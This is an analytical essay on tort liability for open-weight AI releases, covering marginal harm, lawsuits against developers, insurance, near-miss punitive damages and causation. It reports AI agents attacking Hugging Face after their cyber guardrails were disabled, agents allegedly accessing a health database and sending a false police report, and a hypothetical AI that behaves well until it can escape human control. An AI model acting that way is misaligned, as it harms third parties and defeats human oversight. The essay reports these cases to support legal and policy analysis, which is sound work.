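A developer's decision also depends on what its competitors do. If a rival publishes a similar model, customers have less reason to pay for access, so the developer gives up less revenue by publishing its own. Its release may also add less harm, because attackers already have another model. If 90% of the harm from its release would have happened anyway, the additional harm in the earlier example would be $15 million instead of $150 million. A developer that had to pay for 30% of that harm would owe $4.5 million, compared with $45 million if it had published first.

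Liability would then fall most heavily on the first company to publish a model with a new dangerous ability. Each company would have a reason to let someone else go first, and a developer outside the reach of American courts would have the least reason to wait. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If Clark is right, American liability could delay the spread of such abilities but would not prevent it, though the delay could help defenders find and fix flaws.

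A developer should not be able to excuse a release just by arguing that someone else would have published eventually. If every company made that argument, each could use the others' expected releases to justify its own. The argument is more convincing when an equivalent model is already available, but the best open models are still months behind the best closed ones, so a frontier company that published its strongest model today would probably be the first to make those abilities freely available.

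## What have developers done as legal pressure has grown?

Developers moved in different directions on open release as lawsuits against them multiplied between 2023 and 2026. Meta kept its new flagship model closed, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Chinese companies continued to publish theirs. They mostly cited customers, competition or safety as their reasons, though a company that opened a model to avoid paying damages would be unlikely to say so.

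Most of the injury suits concern hosted services, meaning closed models that developers run for their users. Others concern internal systems that a developer was still testing, and only one prominent suit concerns released weights.

| Period | Suits | What the suits concern | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Artists and Getty Images sue Stability AI over copyright | Training, and a model with released weights | Meta publishes Llama 2; Mistral publishes its first model |
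| 2024 | *Garcia* (October) | Hosted service | Mistral keeps Mistral Large closed (February); Meta publishes Llama 3.1 (July) |
| 2025 | *Raine* (August); seven more suits against OpenAI (November) | Hosted service | DeepSeek publishes R1 (January); OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (August); Mistral publishes Mistral Large 3 (December) |
| January to June 2026 | Teenagers sue xAI (March); a stalking victim sues OpenAI (April); Florida sues OpenAI (June) | Hosted services | Meta launches Muse Spark, a closed model (April) |
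| July and August 2026 | The teenagers add Stability AI (July); another suit against xAI (August) | Released weights; hosted service | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3; Meta publishes Muse Glimmer (August) |
| September to November 2026 | A legal group (September) and California (November) sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack; four nonprofits sue five developers (November) | Mainly internal systems | Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 by October |

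### Suits over hosted services

The first injury suits to draw wide attention were about chatbots and suicide. The judge let *Garcia* proceed in May 2025. That August, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had confided in ChatGPT before killing himself.

People who never used the chatbot have sued too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it, but an employee restored it the next day. She also says she warned OpenAI about him in November 2025, and that the company promised to act but did nothing.

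Her strongest allegations depend on OpenAI's control over the account, which the developer of a downloaded model would not have had.

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the state's claims. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable and objects to weak parental controls and age checks. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

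Hosting a model also gives a developer ways to respond to misuse. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, because users made sexualised images of her with its chatbot, Grok. xAI argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit*. A developer that releases its model's weights could make the same argument more easily, but it could seldom sue a user, as xAI did in July 2026 when it accused an American of making child sexual abuse images with Grok.

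### Suits over internal systems

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a different kind of case, because the agents that carried it out used experimental models inside OpenAI. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. LASST argues that OpenAI had turned off its agents' cyber guardrails and given them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

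California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes other incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted on their own, such as by accessing an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

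The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems as of November 12, 2026. They also want it to ban AI systems from doing research on their own to create more capable AI. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the nonprofits have substantial evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for such a broad order.

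These suits give developers little reason to prefer open release. A company must train and test a model before it can publish the weights, so it faces the same risk of an accident during testing whether it plans an open or a closed release. The nonprofits' proposed order would also stop the five companies from developing a more capable model to give away. But the order would not stop Chinese developers, and a long halt could leave them with the most capable models.

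### The suit against Stability AI

One pending injury case concerns released weights. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that someone had used its image models to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse images. On July 7 they added Stability AI, which publishes the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They now allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's models, according to WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

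This appears to be the only American injury suit over what other people did with model weights the defendant had released, though less prominent ones may exist. No court appears to have ruled on the claims against Stability AI, which did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

The plaintiffs mainly argue that Stability AI removed a safeguard it had already used. The company said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and some users objected. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that the company then weakened its protections to satisfy those users, although it could foresee the abuse. They also fault it for publishing the first version, which they say it had trained on data containing child sexual abuse images.

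If the plaintiffs can prove this, they will have good evidence of carelessness, because Stability AI could hardly claim that a precaution it had taken before was impossible. A study that has not yet been peer-reviewed gives some support to their account. It found that people often used a more recent Stability AI model to make sexual images, that this model produced a higher proportion of sexual images than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. These findings are consistent with a commercial motive for dropping the filter but do not prove one.

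The plaintiffs will still need to connect the app to the company's careless decision to drop the filter. If the app used the first version, that later decision could not have caused the images. Their task is easier than that of the family in the hospital attack because they know which app the perpetrator used. But they first sued only xAI, possibly because it is hard to tell which model an app runs.

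The claims against xAI show how much more victims can learn about a hosted service than about an open-weight model. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 images with Grok, and that xAI reported him without including any of the images or the internet address where he made them. The plaintiffs do not describe similar dealings between Stability AI and users of apps built on its models.

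A successful suit against Stability AI could be expensive. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the plaintiffs, says they are suing on behalf of everyone in the United States whose childhood images were altered with apps built on the company's models. They rely partly on Masha's Law, a federal statute. It entitles a victim to at least $150,000 per violation, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos*, so Stability AI would owe at least $150 million if it were liable to 1,000 people. But the statute covers victims of certain federal crimes, so the plaintiffs would have to tie the company to one of those crimes. Proof of carelessness alone would support only their state-law claims.

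Copyright owners have had more success against Stability AI so far. In 2024 a federal judge let artists pursue a claim that the company had encouraged others to infringe their copyrights. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), he thought its chief executive's comments could plausibly show that the company intended this. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that most of Getty Images' suit over the copying of more than 12 million photographs survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026. Publishing weights gives a developer little protection against a suit like Getty's, because the developer did the copying itself before anyone downloaded the model.

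### What developers published and why

Meta was the most prominent American company publishing weights when the chatbot suits began. It released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote at the time that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, and that Meta could share its models because it did not make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

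When Meta switched to Muse Spark, it made its flagship model closed, even though closed models were attracting most of the lawsuits. If developers were releasing open weights to escape liability, Meta should have done the opposite. It might have switched for safety reasons or to earn more from its models.

Meta has also told investors that open release can create liability. Its annual report for 2024 said that it could not control what others did with AI models it had licensed to them, and that their misuse could expose it to legal claims. The warning shows that Meta did not assume giving up control would protect it, though not that it expected to lose a case, since American companies routinely list such risks. When California was considering SB 1047, Meta objected that the bill's liability provisions would discourage open releases.

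OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. Altman had announced the plan in March, so their suit cannot have caused the release. In January, soon after DeepSeek published R1, he had said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about open source. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said it wanted to help organisations that could not afford closed models and encourage people to build on American technology. Altman had delayed the release for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back. The Trump administration was also encouraging such releases. Ramaswamy and Perault point out that its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had a section on promoting open-weight models.

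After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI kept running ChatGPT and selling access to its stronger models, so it remained exposed to every claim about its hosted service and added whatever liability came with the weights. A company can escape liability for a hosted model only if it stops hosting the model, or at least moves many of its users to copies they run themselves.

The French company Mistral has come closer to making that kind of switch. In 2023 it published its first model under Apache 2.0, arguing that open development would help fight censorship and bias. It kept Mistral Large closed in February 2024, released the next version's weights that July for research use only, and published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. But no known judgment against Mistral led to this change. A simpler explanation is that many of its customers want to run models on their own machines, and Chinese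 companies were already offering them strong models for free.

Chinese developers have given several reasons for publishing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that openness attracts talented staff and that the advantage of a closed model does not last. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models bring customers to its cloud business, although the company has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed. The Chinese government's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy also promotes open source. Z.ai said it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons.

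American liability probably doesn't explain these releases, because American victims would have trouble suing a Chinese developer or collecting damages from it. The releases have also attracted many users. Ramaswamy and Perault report that Qwen models had more than 700 million downloads from Hugging Face by January 2026, and that 80% of developers building with open tools use Chinese ones.

Ramaswamy and Perault argue that legal risk and hostility to open models after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 discouraged some American developers from open release, which helped China take the lead. They want lawmakers to promise that developers of open models will not be liable for downstream misuse. Legal uncertainty plausibly deterred some releases, but they do not name a company that kept a model closed for this reason. Their employer's investments also give it an interest in the rule they propose.

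### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, Kimi K3 rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports soon emerged that American officials were considering restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter against restrictions on open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2.

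In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies argue that open models let businesses control their own data, increase competition and help defenders keep up with attackers. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power for startups and researchers. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

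The letter does not mention liability, but a plaintiff suing a signatory over a modified model could use that concession to show that the company knew it could not correct its mistakes. The company could cite the same concession to argue that nobody can be sure which model an attacker used.

After OpenAI's agents recently attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, but the model's guardrails hindered the investigation, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. This shows that defenders can benefit from an open model in an emergency, but not that they benefit more than attackers do. The developer of a closed model could also solve the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders.

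Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that he was most worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, which they could do without publishing any weights.

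He also worried that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models* summarises his view that open weights make such misuse somewhat more likely because developers lose control of them. But he thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little good, since the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

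Amodei instead proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of American models' abilities, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the signatories' claim that wide access generally favours defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while preparing a defence would take years.

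Amodei has the better argument about biology, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that the answer is less clear for cyberattacks. Both sides also had commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open and closed ones. A company's signature may not reveal much about its plans either. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed.

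Others were willing to restrict releases in extreme cases. The founder of Drupal wrote on dri.es that a government should be able to block a release only if there was clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous, though he expected one eventually would be.

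### What would show that liability changed a decision

The two timelines cannot show whether liability affected any of these releases. Several other things changed at the same time, including the strength of Chinese models, government policy and the cost of training. Companies also plan releases months in advance, so a company that releases a model just after a lawsuit may have decided to do so long before the lawsuit.

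Few suits have been brought against developers who publish model weights. Publishing weights may protect them because victims cannot trace the harm. Another possible explanation is that far more people use ChatGPT than run a model themselves, so hosted services might attract more suits even if both kinds of release were equally easy to challenge. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often each kind of release causes harm and how many of the victims sue.

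Company statements are weak evidence of motive, because an executive who wrote that the company should publish a model so that victims could not sue would give those victims an argument for punitive damages. Plaintiffs can often obtain internal emails during a lawsuit, but a company can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential. Documents comparing the expected damages from open and closed release would be the most direct evidence, if they ever became public.

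A company's conduct could also reveal its motive. Suppose a court ordered a developer to pay heavy damages over a chatbot, and the developer then shut down the service and published the weights. That would be strong evidence for the escape claim if the service had been profitable and similar companies without such a judgment kept their weights closed. The evidence would be weaker if the model was already losing customers, because the company might have released the weights anyway.

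An insurer's decision could provide similar evidence. If an insurer refused to cover a developer's hosted service but agreed to cover releasing the same model's weights, and the developer then released them, liability would be a likely reason. A refusal to cover any AI product would not help explain the decision to release the weights, since the developer would be uninsured either way.

The best evidence that liability leads developers to release weights would come from comparing companies that face it with similar companies that don't. Suppose a new law made developers strictly liable for harm done by consumer chatbots but not for services sold to businesses. If four of the ten companies running consumer chatbots published their weights within two years, and only one of ten similar companies selling to businesses did, the law would plausibly have caused some of those releases. But there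 are so few frontier developers that one or two unusual companies could easily produce such a difference.

The Stability AI case could test whether liability can discourage risky releases. If the company loses and other developers of image models then stop publishing weights or restore stronger filters, that would suggest it can. If they do neither, they may think the ruling does not apply to them, or they may have too little money to be worth suing.

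## Does deterrence fail when a released model spreads to many users?

Deterrence largely fails for the users of a released model, because by the time it does harm, so many people may have copies that suing any one of them changes little. Even if Stability AI lost its case and paid heavily, the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded would keep working. Liability can still deter the developer, whose single decision put the copies into circulation, but only if the developer expects to pay for the harm that follows.

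### Why deterrence might fail

Copies of a released model are hard to recall. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives an extreme example. Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass files directly to one another, so no single company could stop the copying. Casper and colleagues report that people download one popular model, gpt-oss-120b, from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

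With that many copies, a model can be dangerous even if almost everyone who has it is harmless. Suppose 3 million people hold a model, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a deadly attack. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 26%

If the threat of damages completely deterred the richest tenth of these people, the chance would fall only to about 24%, because the other nine-tenths have too little money for a lawsuit to deter them. Many real downloads are repeated or automated, so there are fewer people than the download count suggests, but the same arithmetic applies.

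The harm may also come years after release, once someone has found a better way to modify the model, and the developer may never hear about the harm. Tse and colleagues add that users who run a model themselves can remove any labels that mark its output as AI-generated, which leaves investigators with one less clue.

The largest models may have fewer dangerous users. These models need expensive computers and skilled operators, so Tse and colleagues think the risk comes mainly from groups with substantial resources. NTIA notes that large models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal demands to take them down more effective. But developers often publish smaller versions too. Gomes cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which appeared in February 2026 with small models and compressed versions that people could run locally.

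### One decision behind every copy

The main reply is that all 3 million people have the model because one company uploaded it. If the company had kept the weights private, the chance of an attack with this model would have been close to zero instead of 26%, however poor or anonymous the users were. The law therefore needs to influence that one known company before release rather than millions of strangers afterwards.

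On this view, the spread of copies is a reason to hold the developer liable. If the attack would cause $10 billion of damage, a 26% chance of it means $2.6 billion in expected harm. A developer that expected to pay even a tenth of that would need to gain more than $260 million from publishing to come out ahead.

Whether deterrence fails depends on what the developer expects when it decides to release the model, since a later judgment cannot make the released copies any safer. Courts may give the developer little guidance. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first. But they add that the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself make companies more careful.

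### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Even if the law can influence the developer, someone else might be able to prevent the harm at lower cost. Guido Calabresi, who later wrote the *Zuchowicz* decision as a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff described this party as the one best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on that comparison. A court using this test would only have to decide who should have looked for the best precaution, not what that precaution was.

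Whether deterrence fails depends on the type of harm. Suppose a free model helps criminals steal $10 million a year through small frauds, and also creates a 0.1% chance each year that someone will start an epidemic that does $500 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million a year. The table gives invented figures for what each precaution would achieve on its own.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Fraud prevented | Expected epidemic loss prevented |
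|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds the weights | $200 million in lost benefits | $8 million | $400 million |
| Developer filters dangerous biology from the training data | $15 million | $0 | $250 million |
| Host screens uploads and removes altered copies | $5 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Banks delay suspicious payments | $4 million | $6 million | $0 |
| DNA suppliers screen orders | $10 million | $0 | $200 million |

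Banks can prevent the fraud at the lowest cost. The developer could stop it only by withholding the model or making it bad at writing ordinary messages. The fraudster could avoid the harm at no cost by not stealing, but making him liable achieves nothing if he never expects to pay. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. That gives banks a reason to catch fraud whatever tool the fraudster used.

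The developer is in the best position to prevent an epidemic, because it can test the model before anyone else has it and few lawful users need the most dangerous knowledge. The host could do less, because an attacker needs only one copy and may already have one. DNA suppliers could also prevent a lot of harm, so making the developer liable should not relieve them of their own duties. Cyberattacks are an intermediate case, because hospitals can fix their own systems if the developer gives them enough time.

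The argument that deterrence fails when a released model spreads to many users is more serious for catastrophes than for small frauds, which parties other than the developer can prevent. Deterring the developer matters most for catastrophes, but it is also hardest there.

### Losses larger than the developer

A catastrophe could cost more than even a large company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release, though negligence liability still might.

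Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also make a company's officers and directors personally liable after some catastrophes if the company had not hired independent evaluators. That could influence managers who would otherwise risk only the company's money. But the managers could not pay for a catastrophe either, and the company might buy insurance to cover their liability.

Another response is to make developers buy insurance. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses requiring it before developers train or deploy advanced AI. An insurer with its own money at stake would charge more for a dangerous release or refuse to cover it. But a developer that nobody can successfully sue has little to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance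 probably will not work without liability.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes nuclear power as a model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. Together these provide about $16 billion. Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, so victims would not have to divide the blame among the developer, the host and whoever modified the model.

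Trout also hopes that compulsory insurance would reduce the "winner's curse". If several developers estimate the danger of a release, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. An insurer with a more realistic estimate could charge that developer a higher premium.

Insurance would work differently for a free release than for a nuclear power station. A nuclear insurer can keep inspecting the plant, and the operator can shut it down. An insurer covering published weights would have to require its tests before the upload, then bear the risk for as long as the copies remained useful. It would probably want payment in advance. For a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion claim, the premium would have to exceed $10 million. A company that sells hosting might be able to afford that, but a university laboratory probably could not.

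Insurers would also struggle to price the coverage. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. Insurers can learn little from those harms about the cost of a mass-casualty attack. A fund the size of the one for nuclear accidents would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability can greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury, leaving them worse off unless the added safety is worth more to them than the extra cost.

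A legislature could instead require a bond, as American law does for oil companies that drill on federal land. The developer would deposit money before release and get it back after several years if nobody had proved a claim. Victims would have something to collect even if the developer went bankrupt. But a large bond would be hardest on small developers, and it would not cover harm that occurred after the money was returned.

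### Punishing near-catastrophes

Weil's best-known answer to losses too large for a developer to pay is punitive damages for "near misses", smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that courts should award these damages while the developer can still pay, because a judgment for an actual catastrophe would be unenforceable.

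Suppose a release carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $1 billion in expected harm, and its developer has $50 billion. The release also carries a 10% chance of a near miss, in which an attacker makes a dangerous virus that infects only a few people and causes $20 million in damage. If the developer had to pay $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, it would expect to pay $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. It would then have a reason to take the catastrophe fully into account.

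The Constitution might not allow such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and this one would be 500 times the ordinary damages. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that case involved deliberate fraud, and *State Farm* came later. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's article, says courts or legislatures would have to make punitive damages more widely available.

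Near misses must also be common enough that the developer can pay the award. If the chance of one were only 1%, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer has. Weil acknowledges in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for unpayable losses if warning shots are unlikely. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that gives no warning because it behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. A person planning a biological attack might also succeed on the first attempt.

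Open release makes the proposal harder to apply because someone must connect the near miss to a particular model. Police might find a copy on the attacker's computer, but a jury would still have to estimate how much worse the attack could have been and how much the model had helped.

### A developer beyond the court's reach

None of these penalties will deter a developer that expects never to pay them. Many leading open models come from China. A Chinese company with a large American business has assets that a court might seize, but a small laboratory with no American office may have none. In 2017 a court in Wuhan agreed to enforce a California judgment, but later guidance from China's Supreme People's Court lets judges refuse to enforce any part of a foreign award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. The punitive damages Weil proposes would therefore be especially hard to collect.

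American hosts are easier to reach. A law could forbid them to distribute a highly capable model unless its developer had insurance or a U.S. representative to answer lawsuits. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold companies that host open models liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, although section 230 might block such claims. They warn that such liability could discourage companies from providing services that open developers need. A host might also remove many harmless models whose developers could not afford to comply.

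Such duties would also be easy to avoid, since a developer could use a foreign website or BitTorrent. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward channels that nobody can monitor. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore workplace rules, but it doesn't show that blocking a dangerous model would stop no attackers.

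Gomes would prefer to build controls into the chips that run AI that could record or limit unapproved training. These controls could reach people who modify a foreign model, whoever published it. But they would not affect chips already in use, and he himself cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. They could also let governments watch lawful users who chose an open model for privacy.

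### When an equal model was already available

A developer that a court can reach may still argue that its release made no difference. The victim will have a harder time disproving this once several developers have published similar models.

Suppose Developer A publishes a model in January and Developer B publishes an equally capable one in May. Criminals use the models to cause $20 million of harm a month when only one is available and $21 million when both are.

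| Models published | Harm, January to April | Harm, May to December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only A's | $80 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| Only B's | $0 | $160 million | $160 million |
| Both | $80 million | $168 million | $248 million |

B's release adds $8 million to the total, and A's adds $88 million. If each developer paid only for the harm its own release added, they would pay $96 million between them. Victims would bear the other $152 million, even though none of the harm would have happened if both developers had kept their weights private.

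If a criminal uses B's model to hurt someone in September, B can say that the criminal would have used A's model instead, which makes the victim's case harder. Someone hurt in March has a good answer to the same defence from A, because only A's model was available then.

Courts sometimes make exceptions when harm has more than one sufficient cause. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fire would have done the damage alone. But both fires were burning, whereas the criminal in September used only one model. The victim might compare B to a gunman, who is still responsible if a second gunman was waiting nearby. B would compare itself to a shop that sold a gun the shop next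 door also stocked. B's comparison is closer, because the criminal chose to use the model.

A court could still make B prove its defence. Ramakrishnan cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool. The motel had provided neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Since nobody had seen the accident, the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failures had not caused the deaths. B might likewise have to show that A's model would have worked just as well for this attack.

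Some developers will already have evidence that an attacker could have used another model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They gave more weight to what the release would add than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little to fix an open model afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical problems in dangerous biology, and that the DeepSeek and Moonshot models performed similarly. OpenAI could use this to argue that an attacker had other options, though a victim could reply that Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same hostile training.

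The harm a release adds, called its marginal risk, also helps in deciding whether the release was reasonable. If A's model is already public, keeping B's private would give up many benefits to prevent only $8 million of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as one way to assess open releases, but says it is hard to estimate because it depends so much on how people use the model.

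The small additions that Wallace and colleagues warned about can build up quickly. If ten successive releases each raised expected harm by 10%, it would end up about 2.6 times as high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore opposes judging open models only against earlier open models. Bengio and colleagues recommend first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then measuring additions against that limit. This would stop the gradual increase, but the developer whose model crossed the limit could face severe restrictions for adding only a little risk.

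### Harm that comes too late to sue

A victim who can prove all this may still sue too late. In California, people generally have two years to sue over an injury, starting when they suspect, or should suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused it. The two years run even if they don't know whose wrongdoing it was. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman whose mother had taken DES suspected by 1978 that the drug's makers had done something wrong. She could not identify the manufacturer and sued only after *Sindell* made identifying it unnecessary. The California Supreme Court held that she was too late. A hospital patient's family could lose its claim in the same way while investigators were still trying to identify the attacker's model. The family could avoid this by suing unnamed defendants in a California court and adding the developer later, but it would have only a few years to add it.

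Some states also set a deadline for suing that runs from the defendant's conduct, so it can expire before anyone is hurt. In *CTS v. Waldburger* (2014), landowners learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, but the company they blamed had sold the land in 1987. The US Supreme Court held that federal law did not override North Carolina's ten-year limit. A court might start such a deadline for a released model on the day it was uploaded. The EU's new Product Liability Directive generally gives people ten years to sue from when a product reached the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

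Legislatures could start every deadline for suing when the harm occurs. Developers and insurers would object that they could never rule out new claims, and that witnesses and test records might disappear before a trial. The change might also help few victims. Many other models will probably match a 2027 model by 2037, so a victim would often lose on causation anyway.

Legal claims that come years after a release are weak deterrents, even when victims can bring them. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a $1 billion payment due in ten years as a cost of about $390 million today, and the managers who approved the release may have left by then.

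### Immunity in exchange for precautions

Some proposals would offer developers immunity to encourage them to be more careful. Nobel and colleagues suggest protecting developers that disclose the information outsiders need to audit their models, while making it harder to escape liability for recklessly distributing dangerous models. A broader version could make a developer immune from negligence claims over the release itself if it hired an approved auditor to test the model after hostile retraining and took any precautions the auditor required. The developer would lose this immunity if it had hidden or falsified anything.

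This could help small developers, who would know what they had to do and would not need to fear a ruinous lawsuit. It would also encourage testing, because the results would protect the developer instead of giving victims evidence against it.

But an audit can only describe what people know how to do with a model at the time. If someone finds a better way to modify it two years later, the developer keeps its immunity and the public still faces the new danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think legislatures should be careful about letting regulatory compliance protect developers from tort claims. Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, which gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Large companies might also persuade the government to approve expensive precautions that smaller rivals could not afford.

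### Rules that apply before release

A regulator can act without waiting for an identifiable victim, proof of causation or a solvent defendant. Ramakrishnan would give independent experts or officials the power to check that frontier developers are investigating and reducing their models' risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both regulation and tort law, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

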